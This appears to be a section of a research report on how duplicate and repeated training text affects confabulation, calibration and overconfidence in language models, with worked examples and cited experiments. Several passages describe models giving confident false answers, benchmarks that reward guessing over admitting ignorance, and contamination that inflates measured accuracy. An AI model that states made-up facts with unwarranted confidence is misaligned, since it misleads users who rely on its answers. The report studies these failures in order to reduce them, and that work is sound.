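Miao and Kearns (final version February 2026) wanted to vary the single-mention rate while keeping the draws independent. They gave each fact a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of having more than x copies is x^(−γ). With γ = 1, one fact in ten has more than ten copies, and with γ = 2, one in a hundred does. They then drew the training statements at random from this collection. Raising γ shifts the training data from many repeated facts to mostly single mentions.

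The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were lists from the film database IMDb, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. After writing a director's name, such a model chooses the genre from that name alone, so it may add the genre of another film by the same director. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and wrote 10,000 more. The share of false lists rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50 percent, as the single-mention rate went from 0 to 100 percent.

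This increase is half as steep as the bound for a calibrated model. With a single-mention rate of 100 percent and an error rate of 50 percent, the bound holds only if miscalibration was at least about 0.45, after allowing 0.05 for sampling. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the single-mention rate. They considered fitting exact coefficients to the bound, but these varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they used the bound as a qualitative guide.

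Next, they kept the training sample fixed and added one extra count for each pair of neighbouring items in some of its lists. Doing this for 312 lists, about 6 percent of a corpus of 5,000, raised miscalibration and, in some cases, halved the error rate. The benefit was greatest when most facts appeared only once. It disappeared when they gave every list the extra count, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

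The experiments with neural networks used 10,000 synthetic biographies, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on samples with single-mention rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. They measured how often the models confabulated when writing biographies freely, and how often they made errors when completing a sentence such as one giving a named person's birthday. Models trained on data with fewer single mentions learned faster, confabulated less and made fewer errors in completing sentences.

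They then tested deliberate repetition on T5-small, using data with a single-mention rate of about 28 percent. Late in training, they began showing the model 5 percent of the examples ten times as often as the rest. The confabulation rate fell by about 40 percent, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Errors in prompted recall dipped and then levelled off near where they had been, whereas they kept falling in a model trained without the repetition.

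The effect depended on the type of model and the timing.

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no change | Less confabulation | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 8 to 10% less confabulation | More confabulation | Little or no change |

T5 has one component that reads the whole input in both directions and another that writes the output. GPT-2, like most current chatbots, is a single network that reads from left to right. The relevant result for such models is therefore the drop of 8 to 10 percent, not the drop of 40 percent. The late repetition that worked for T5 might even make a GPT-2-style model worse. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs learn differently from uneven data, but they did not test this, and the bound does not predict it.

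The researchers report significant reductions in confabulation in six of eight settings. However, the test they describe compares the distribution of miscalibration before and after the repetition, so it is weaker evidence about confabulation itself. They judged that repeating 15 percent of examples five times gave the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Reductions reached 62 percent in some settings, but these required 2.5 times the usual computation.

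### Does the model know more, or talk about less?

A model can lower its confabulation rate without learning anything, by writing more often about the few people it knows well. If 5 percent of the biographies appear ten times as often as the rest, they account for

$$\frac{0.05\times 10}{0.05\times 10+0.95}\approx 34\%$$

of the training examples at that stage. Suppose the model devotes the same share of its own output to these people and always gets them right. If its error rate for everyone else stays the same, its overall error rate still falls by about a third. This is close to the 40 percent drop in T5-small.

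Miao and Kearns propose much the same mechanism, in which repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it draws less often on uncertain ones, where true statements and plausible falsehoods look alike. Errors in prompted recall stayed steady, which fits this account, because a model that had learned more about everyone should also have answered more questions correctly. The published confabulation rate covers all the output together. A separate rate for people whose biographies were not repeated would show how much of the effect comes from a shift in what the model writes about.

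The change of subject helps someone who wants a few random true biographies. But suppose the training text repeats Ana's biography and not Chloe's. When a user asks about Chloe, the model cannot avoid an error by writing about Ana instead.

Miao and Kearns acknowledge this risk and advise developers to check which examples they repeat. They compare the risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of an Anthropic model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They chose their own repeated examples at random, but they suspect that choosing facts mentioned only once would work better, because random choice wastes some repetitions on facts the model already knows.

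The experiments also don't show how much verbatim memorization the repetition caused, although reducing such memorization is one of the main reasons to deduplicate. A biography that the model recites word for word from its training data counts as a success in the confabulation test, and none of the four quantities that the team tracked during training measures copying.

### The argument against universal deduplication

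Miao and Kearns say their findings challenge the assumption that deduplication is always beneficial, but each part of their argument has a problem. They argue that deduplication raises the single-mention rate, which raises the minimum confabulation rate, and that repetition reduces confabulation in their experiments.

The single-mention rate is a share of facts, not of texts. Kalai and Vempala allow many documents to give the same fact, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) also defines the rate by counting statements. Removing near-duplicates turns Ana's birthplace into a single-mention fact but leaves Ben's with ten mentions. The number of single-mention facts that deduplication adds therefore depends on how many facts appear only in copies of one text.

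The single-mention rate can also change without any change in how often the corpus states a fact. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 documents are copies of a cookie notice and 30,000 others give single-mention facts. Deleting the notices raises the rate from 30 to 50 percent because the total falls to 60,000 documents. A calibrated model would then make more false statements per document, only because it would write fewer cookie notices.

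Deduplication can even lower the share of facts stated only once by removing some of those facts altogether. If a filter deletes template articles like the earlier ones about small towns, the towns' population figures no longer count toward that share, but the model also has less information to learn from.

A more serious problem is that a deduplicated corpus is not an independent sample from the original source. Suppose the 100,000 statements in the worked example consist of 30,000 single-mention facts and 7,000 facts with ten identical copies each. Exact deduplication leaves 37,000 statements, all of them single mentions:

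| | Before deduplication | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 100,000 | 37,000 |
| Different facts | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Single-mention rate | 30% | 100% |
| Chance that the source's next statement gives a new fact | About 30% | About 30% |

Applying the Good-Turing estimate to the deduplicated corpus would imply that the source's next statement is almost certain to give a new fact. That is wrong, because the corpus still contains every fact it contained before. The estimate assumes that statements are drawn independently, and deduplication breaks that assumption. Each of the 7,000 repeated facts makes up about one in 10,000 of the source's statements, so it should appear 3.7 times on average in 37,000 independent draws. In the deduplicated corpus, all 7,000 appear exactly once, which would practically never happen by chance.

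The theorem still applies here because it holds for any method of turning the original sample into a model, including one that first removes duplicates. The single-mention rate to use is therefore the original 30 percent, with miscalibration measured against the original source. For a given level of miscalibration, deduplication does not raise the minimum rate of confabulation.

Deduplication could still change how miscalibrated a model is. A model trained on the 37,000 statements might devote 30 percent of its output to unseen statements, as a calibrated model should. Or it might learn that facts never repeat, and make up nearly everything it writes. Deduplication might therefore increase confabulation. Whether it does depends on how models learn from the altered corpus, so the bound alone can't settle the question.

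Miao and Kearns also derived a version of the bound for cases where the true source is unknown. It compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training sample, which adds another sampling term. This term is about 0.027 with 100,000 statements and about 200 probability groups. The new version still assumes independent draws, so it does not solve the problem for deduplicated corpora.

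The original web corpus isn't an independent sample either. If a crawler fetched Ana's page ten times, the ten copies are closer to one draw than to ten, and counting them separately makes the corpus look more complete than it is. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contains duplicates and is not independent. They also mention deduplication as one reason to expect some facts to appear only once, even in a corpus that covers most of the web.

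Suppose a developer deduplicates the example corpus and then deliberately includes each of the 7,000 facts ten times. This restores the original corpus exactly, so training would produce the same model. But Miao and Kearns treat deliberate repetition as adding miscalibration while leaving the single-mention rate unchanged, at 100 percent in this case. If the same copies had come from the web, they would have lowered the rate to 30 percent. Anyone using the bound must therefore first decide which source of statements the model should match.

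The experiments did not compare a corpus with its deduplicated version. Every training sample in the main comparison had 10,000 biographies. At a single-mention rate of 99.8 percent, nearly all of them described different people. At 15.5 percent, they could describe at most 5,775 people, because everyone else appeared at least twice. The models with fewer single mentions therefore had far fewer people to learn about, which by itself could make them more accurate. Developers do have to choose between including more facts and mentioning each fact more often, but that is a different choice from whether to remove duplicates.

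*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the opposite advice on equally limited evidence. It recommends deduplication to reduce confabulation, citing a study in which machine translation systems produced fewer false outputs after researchers removed repetitive sentences and noisy translations. Because the researchers removed both, the improvement can't be credited to deduplication alone. Translation systems also have a source sentence to work from, so the result may not apply to a model writing a biography from memory.

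In Miao and Kearns's experiments, repeating selected examples during fine-tuning reduced false statements in free writing for some small models. They say it is unclear whether the result extends beyond structured biographies. Heavy repetition might also make models worse at tasks that require learning a rule, such as addition or counting the letters in a word, but they leave this for future work.

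### Uneven data can speed up learning

There is better evidence that an uneven distribution of facts can help a model learn. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program reworded each biography from templates every time it appeared, so the models almost never saw the same text twice. For each person, they tested the models on wordings not used for that person in training. In this report's terms, they varied mention counts while keeping copy counts at about one.

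The models learned in three phases. They first picked up general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level possible with these statistics but no information about individuals. They began to link people to their own details only after this plateau. Doubling the number of people in the data nearly doubled the length of the plateau.

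During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to where the model uses it. To test this, the team trained new models but replaced their attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new models had no plateau. This suggests that a model must first learn how to look people up, and that it can learn this from a small group of people.

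Making some people more frequent than others shortened the plateau. The team set the frequency of the person ranked k in proportion to k^(−α), so α = 0 makes everyone equally frequent. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At α = 0.8, the most frequent person appears about 40 times as often as the hundredth. More uneven data slowed learning again, probably because the models overfitted to a few people.

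After the plateau, uneven data became a disadvantage because the models took longest to learn about the people who appeared least often. The best approach was to train first on a small group and then on everyone equally. The gains were large, especially when there were many people to learn about.

Miao and Kearns cite this work as a reason to expect benefits from uneven data, and their early repetition for GPT-2 resembles Zucchet and colleagues' opening phase. But Zucchet and colleagues tested facts repeated in new wording, so their results give a reason to value Ben's ten pages and little evidence about Ana's ten identical ones.

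Learning more facts did not prevent confabulation in these experiments. During the plateau, when a model had to predict the birthplace of a person it had never seen, it spread its probability over the possible towns according to how common they were. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about unseen people, though with less confidence than for people in its training data. This happened even though no one in the training population was rare at that point.

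Fine-tuning on new people also damaged what the models already knew. Within a few hundred steps, the models performed far worse on the original people and had learned little about the new ones. Fine-tuning on some of the original people instead did not cause this damage. Similarly, Miao and Kearns found that repeating familiar examples late in training left T5-small's recall roughly unchanged.

### Why trained chatbots still guess

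Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to models that write without a prompt and never decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to prompted models that can say "I don't know", and to other kinds of error. The paper starts from the premise that a model that writes only valid statements must in some sense be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones.

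They imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the source and half are falsehoods chosen at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. If there are |E| possible falsehoods, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. For a set of valid statements V, they prove that

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

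where err is the share of false statements in the model's output and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is its error rate on the test. Here δ is no longer a confidence level. It is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the probability that the source gives them. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of the test statements, at least about 20 percent of its output must be false, less the two corrections.

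The factor of 2 is easiest to see for falsehoods that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. When the model rejects true statements, calibration requires it to put a similar amount of probability on other statements below the threshold, most of which are false.

Kalai and colleagues then derive a version of the earlier bound for arbitrary facts. Here, the single-mention rate is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. The guarantee requires a large corpus because it subtracts a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples, this term is about 0.33, enough to cancel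 a single-mention rate of 30 percent. With 100 million, it falls to 0.015.

They also explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down would reduce its training loss. Pretraining lowers this loss, so it should remove such errors. Later training has other aims and can make a model less calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never confabulates, but it is badly miscalibrated in this sense. The bound therefore doesn't make confabulation inevitable in a finished chatbot.

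Kalai and colleagues blame its persistence partly on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess can then only help. Of ten popular benchmarks that they reviewed, nine give no credit for saying "I don't know". They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right should then expect a score of

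$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and the model gains by answering only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard improves a model's score. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The team ran four models on 4,326 factual questions, and the table gives average scores without and with the safeguard. For the last column, the team told the models in the instructions that declining earned half a point. This creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, and the team converted the scores to that scale.

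| Model | Ordinary accuracy | One-point penalty, stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models but also lowered their ordinary accuracy scores, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it. The safeguard required no change to the training data, so two chatbots built from the same deduplicated corpus can confabulate at very different rates.

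## Calibration and honesty: what repetition teaches a model about confidence

This section uses "generation calibration" for the property in Kalai and Vempala's bound, which concerns how often a model writes a statement. Answer calibration, the more familiar kind, means that answers the model gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. A model can have either one without the other, and duplicate text can affect both.

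### Two kinds of calibration

Suppose a source states the birthplaces of 100 people equally often, and each person was born in one of ten towns. The training data cover 70 of them. A model with generation calibration writes each of the 70 known birthplaces 1 percent of the time. It spreads the remaining 30 percent of its output evenly over the 300 possible statements about the other 30 people. Each of those statements gets 0.1 percent, which is also the average rate at which the source makes them. Nine in ten are false, so 27 percent of everything the model writes is false.

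If a user asks about all 100 people, the model answers correctly for the 70 it knows and guesses correctly for about three of the other 30. This accuracy doesn't determine how sure the model claims to be. The table compares three models that know the same facts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing about the 30 unknown people | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| False statements in free writing | 27% | 0% | 0% |
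| Confidence in answers about the 70 known people | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence in answers about the 30 unknown people | 95% | 10% | 60% |
| Generation calibration | Yes | No | No |
| Answer calibration | No | Yes | No |

When Model A gives an answer a 95 percent probability, it is right only 73 percent of the time. Deliberate repetition reduced confabulation in some of Miao and Kearns's small models but raised their miscalibration. A developer using it would want Model B, which writes only about people it knows and still answers with the right confidence. But repetition could also produce Model C. If many of the repeated biographies name one town, the model may give that town a 60 percent probability for anyone it doesn't know, and be right 10 percent of the time. Miao and Kearns's measure of miscalibration covers only generation, so a high value doesn't distinguish B from C.

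Answer calibration also depends on whether researchers read confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or ask the model to state a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that training on human ratings made token probabilities less well calibrated but stated numbers better calibrated. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

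Ranking answers by confidence is a separate ability from calibration. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.956 and 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that stated 99 percent confidence in every right answer and 95 percent in every wrong one would score 1 and still be badly overconfident.

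### A thousand copies of a rumour

Suppose the ten independent pages about Ben give his birthplace as Milan, while 1,000 sites carry identical copies of a false report that he was born in Turin. The training loss counts every copy. The table shows what a model would learn if it reproduced the frequencies in its training data.

| Corpus | Pages for Turin | Pages for Milan | Probability of Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
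| Before deduplication | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After near-duplicate removal | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| After semantic removal | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A careful reader would get a better estimate by counting independent authors than by counting copies. If each independent author is right 60 percent of the time and only two towns are possible, each page multiplies the odds for its town by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten pages for Milan against one for the other town give odds of 1.5⁹, about 38 to 1, so Milan has a probability of 97 percent. The other 999 copies of the rumour don't count, because a site that copies without checking would have published the same text whether or not it was true. Removing near-duplicates therefore brings the model close to the right answer, but removing semantic duplicates also discards the evidence that ten separate authors agreed.

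The case for keeping frequencies is that sites sometimes use judgment about what they copy. An editor who reprints an agency report has chosen that agency over others, and many readers have had a chance to spot mistakes in a table of boiling points that many sites reuse. If people copy true reports even slightly more often than false ones, the number of copies is evidence of whether a report is true. It also indicates how well known a subject is, which would help a model judge whether it is likely to know more about that subject.

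Models pick up signs of reliability from agreement in their training data. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Texts in two styles gave conflicting details, each in five wordings. The model then gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style version in 63.9 percent of test statements, and favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5 percent.

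To find out where such preferences come from, the team trained a model on conflicting biographies of the same people, attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies with no named source mostly supported one group, by as much as nine to one. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group. It learned to prefer the well-supported group for these people too, but had almost no preference when the extra support was equal. Semantic deduplication would remove much of the agreement that this kind of learning needs. The experiment didn't test whether identical copies of one article would make the model trust a source as much.

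When documents are in the prompt, a second copy from the same source sways models almost as much as a copy from a different source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting tables about fictional entities, one from a government body and one from a social media user. Without repetition, most models favoured the government. Adding a second copy of the social media table, credited to the same user, shifted preferences by 30 points on average. Crediting the copy to a different user shifted them by 34. Printing the table once with both users named above it shifted them by only 6, which suggests that the models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

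This shows that models don't discount repetition on their own, but it doesn't measure what copies in a corpus do, because reading a prompt is different from training. Models can learn to discount repetition. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, together with an instruction to consider credibility, removed 79 percent of the effect of repetition in one comparison and kept 73 percent of the original preference between sources.

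### Repeated falsehoods in training

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when a corpus states a truth and a falsehood equally often. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. He then added up the probabilities that a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent.

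With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0 percent, while smaller models showed no preference for them. When all the errors of one type came from a single false rule, the share was 48.8 percent, and 49.3 percent when the solutions had equal length, so even the largest of these models did not favour the correct solutions. Krestnikov found one exception, a false rule with a share of 55.6 percent, and has no explanation for it. A rumour resembles the consistent errors because every copy makes the same mistake. It may be even harder to filter out, because a false birthplace, unlike an arithmetic error, usually can't be detected in other ways.

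Existing knowledge protects a model against false training text up to a point. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share that gave a plausible false answer.

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the falsehood |
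|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25 and 35 percent. The models moved from the right answer to the wrong one without showing more uncertainty, and their answers about individual facts tended to change abruptly after a long period of stability. This is bad for calibration, because nothing in the answers would warn a user that the training data contained conflicting versions.

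These percentages don't apply to web corpora, since the models trained only on statements about the chosen facts. The team also raised the mention count of each falsehood by stating it in many styles and formats, and a near-duplicate filter would do little against a campaign that rewords its claims this way.

A filter can delete a correction, because a corrected news story is usually a near-duplicate of the faulty one. If 1,000 sites carry the faulty version and ten carry the corrected one, a filter that keeps a random page from the cluster has a 99 percent chance of keeping the error. Removing exact duplicates first lowers that chance to 50 percent, because it leaves one copy of each version. Keeping the most recently crawled page, as Okazaki and colleagues did, would favour the correction if most of the faulty pages are older.

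### Frequency and confidence

Models also tend to be more confident in answers that their training data made familiar. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Between 40 and 70 percent of ChatGPT's wrong answers named something better known than the correct answer. Between 20 and 40 percent named something that Wikipedia mentions together with the subject more often than the correct answer, such as a film's producer instead of its director.

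When ChatGPT answered questions about songs incorrectly, its confidence correlated at 0.66 with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the song and the answer. The correlation was 0.50 for films and close to zero for basketball, where players and their birthplaces rarely appear in the same article. Adding these counts to the confidence estimate lowered the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.356 to 0.050. The counts evidently contain information about reliability that the models' own probabilities lack.

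Fame alone doesn't explain such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested newer models on questions that offered two scientists as candidates. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one Claude setting, for example, the error rate fell from 34.2 to 17.4 percent. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an institution, that override a detail in the question. The two studies agree that a page that mentions two names together strengthens the association between them, and 1,000 copies may strengthen it far more than the evidence warrants. But Ni and colleagues' counts come from Wikipedia, which has one article per subject, so they provide little evidence about the effect of copies.

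A model's stated confidence may have less to do with the facts. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for its origins in the public training data of several models. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a confidence figure. They then compared each text's gradient with the gradient of the model's whole response to estimate the text's influence. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, texts on the subject had more influence in 1.42 comparisons for each one in which they had less. In the 13-billion-parameter model the ratio was only 0.78, so generic texts about confidence had more influence.

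Such gradient comparisons are noisy, and the team didn't retrain a model without the texts to confirm that they had an influence. If the result holds, cutting Ana's ten pages to one might hardly change the confidence number in a model's answers about her, even if it changes how often those answers are right. That would make answer calibration worse without any change in tone.

### When a model recognizes a name

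Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that connects familiarity to confabulation more directly. Researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person, and found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. A well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a set of "known entity" features that suppress this circuit. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate those features, so the model declines to answer.

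To test this, the researchers activated the features for known answers while asking about Batkin, and the model answered fairly consistently that he plays chess. Ferrando (2024), in *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models*, reports similar internal signals for known and unknown entities, and could use them to make a model refuse questions about known people.

The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. Recognition switches off the default refusal, so the model answers anyway. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Weakening the features for known names eventually made it decline to answer.

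Recognition does seem to come well before reliable knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented names. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, internal activity separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. Yet that model didn't describe any famous athlete correctly five times out of five, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, did so for only 19. The grading was strict and counted some cut-off answers as wrong, but a more lenient standard raised the counts only to 6 and 33. In 2,520 answers, the models refused twice and hedged once.

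Older results fit the same account. Sun and colleagues let models answer "unsure". When GPT-4 failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer instead of declining 39 percent of the time for popular entities and 20 percent for rare ones. Llama 2 70B didn't show this pattern (36 percent for popular entities and 41 percent for rare ones), perhaps because its fine-tuning had linked refusal to recognition less well. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes questions about places that don't exist, suggests that models do better with very rare and very common subjects, because they either register that they know nothing or know enough to spot a fake. The risk of making something up should then be greatest for subjects in between.

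None of these studies varied the amount of boilerplate in training, so we can only infer its effect. A photographer's name might appear in the credit line of 50,000 pages, or a solicitor's in a legal notice that many companies share. Each copy gives the model another chance to learn the name but adds no facts about the person. If this repetition is enough to activate the features for known entities, the model will answer questions about the photographer that it should decline. Removing the repeated lines would then reduce confabulation by keeping the name unfamiliar.

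Ana's ten identical pages could have a similar effect. If the model learns mostly the page's wording, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, ten copies might make Ana's name familiar but leave her birthplace hard to recall. Ben's ten pages should make his name equally familiar and his birthplace much easier to recall. Researchers could test this by inserting invented names into credit lines, identical biographies and varied biographies, choosing the number of copies at random, and comparing how often the model declines to answer.

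### Claims that lose their source

Cutting repeated passages can also separate a claim from its source. Suppose a satirical website ends every article with the same 60-word notice that its stories are invented. A filter for repeated passages would cut the notice and keep the articles, because each article is unique. The model would then train on hundreds of false stories in the newspaper style that Llama 2 favoured when texts conflicted.

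Less dramatic cases are probably more common. Press releases, court summaries and scientific abstracts often open with a standard paragraph that names the organization responsible. If deduplication removes that paragraph, one party's claim reads like an established fact. A filter that only removes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens would leave a short phrase such as "according to Reuters", but one that compares lines might remove it. Removing whole documents keeps the attribution on the surviving page but deletes the record of who else published the claim.

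Models probably use this information. The fine-tuned Llama 2 learned to prefer some invented newspapers over others from an opening phrase that named them. All 13 models in the prompt experiments gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. If a developer masks the loss on a repeated attribution instead of cutting it, the source stays in the model's context as it learns the claim, but the model isn't trained to name the source.

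### Copied test questions

Repetition can also mislead developers about how accurate a model is. Benchmark questions and their answers circulate on the web, so a model trained on them may only be recalling the answers. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis that searched the C4 training dataset for test examples from various standard tasks and found up to 14.4 percent of them word for word, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. GPT-3's developers removed test examples that shared any run of 13 words with the training data, a cautious rule that flagged up to 90 percent of the examples in some tasks.

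When a model has memorized some of a test's answers, the test can hide overconfidence as well as inflate accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 90 percent confidence to every answer and gets 60 percent of new questions right. If it has memorized the answers to 14.4 percent of the test questions, its measured accuracy rises to about 66 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy then appears to be 24 points, although it is 30 on new questions. A developer who adjusts the model's confidence to fit this test will leave it overconfident on new questions.

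Ordinary deduplication helps only partly. It might reduce a test question from 50 copies to one, which makes the answer harder to memorize but leaves the question in the corpus. To remove it completely, the developer has to compare the training data with the test. Lee and colleagues did this, and where a text appeared in both, they deleted the training copy and kept the test copy. Their methods would still miss a translated or reworded question.

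### What training to abstain can repair

Later training can prevent many confabulations, whatever the corpus looked like. As Kalai and Vempala note, developers already use it to reduce false statements, though this worsens generation calibration. The change resembles moving from Model A to Model B. In one *HalluLens* test with non-existent entities, Llama 3.1 405B wrongly accepted only 2.28 percent as real. Some models could improve a lot. The Polish models had a nearly perfect internal signal for invented names, but their answers almost never reflected it.

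Training on human ratings can encourage overconfidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that reward models score plain statements above hedged ones, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work in which reward models favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. Developers who want models to express uncertainty honestly have to correct for this. Some of this overconfidence may be easy to correct, since *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that adjusting just ten internal components greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence.

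*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that abstains based on familiarity will abstain most often on rarely mentioned entities. For example, the model might have stored Chloe's birthplace but still decline to answer because her name is unfamiliar. The paper also found that changing a model's activations can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. Training a model to abstain also cannot restore a fact that a filter has deleted from the corpus.

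Repeated falsehoods are the hardest to repair this way, because the model handles them like facts it has learned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a safeguard that declines to answer when two answers to the same question differ, which works only if the model's wrong answers vary. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three more samples. All three matched the original answer in four of the nine errors made by one model and two of the eight made by the other. The numbers are small, but a model that learned Turin from 1,000 copies of a rumour would probably pass such a check too. To train it to express less confidence in that answer, a developer needs outside information, such as a verified answer or a count of the independent sources behind each claim. That count can't be recovered from the corpus after semantic deduplication.

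## Removing, keeping or reweighting copies in real corpora

The developers of the main open corpora chose their deduplication methods mostly by training small models on different versions of the text and comparing their benchmark scores. The benchmarks test general abilities such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. Controlled experiments show that repetition can damage those abilities, and that the damage depends on how much text repeats and how often.

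### What repetition costs

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained each of their models on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, 90 percent of the tokens came from text used once, and the other 10 percent came from a small pool of text repeated many times. They varied the size of the pool but kept its share of training fixed, so a smaller pool was repeated more often.

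The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of 0.1 percent of the training data repeated about 100 times. This raised the model's loss on held-out text nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. (The paper's abstract gives the equivalent size as 400 million, half the original.) The repeats made up a tenth of the training text, and leaving them out would have done far less harm.

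Simple arithmetic suggests why training would push a model this way. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of roughly 2.0 per token on ordinary text, a model with 400 million has about 2.2, and text that a model knows by heart has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth and predicts everything else only as well as the smaller one, its average training loss is

$$0.9\times 2.2+0.1\times 0=1.98$$

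This is slightly below 2.0, so memorizing the pool helps in training even if it halves the model's effective size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorize the pool but needs much of its capacity to do so. The model can't memorize a larger pool with fewer repeats, and memorizing a tiny pool takes little capacity. In their runs, the damage was indeed worst when the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

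Repetition hurt the models' ability to copy text from the prompt much more than their other abilities. The team put the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book into the prompt 11 times and measured how well models predicted the repeats. With only 3 percent of training tokens repeated, at the most harmful repeat count, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, though their general loss matched that of models only about 15 percent smaller. So repetition in training can make a model worse at copying from its prompt even as it gets better at reciting its training data. It might also make a model worse at answering from a document that the user supplies, but the team did not test this.

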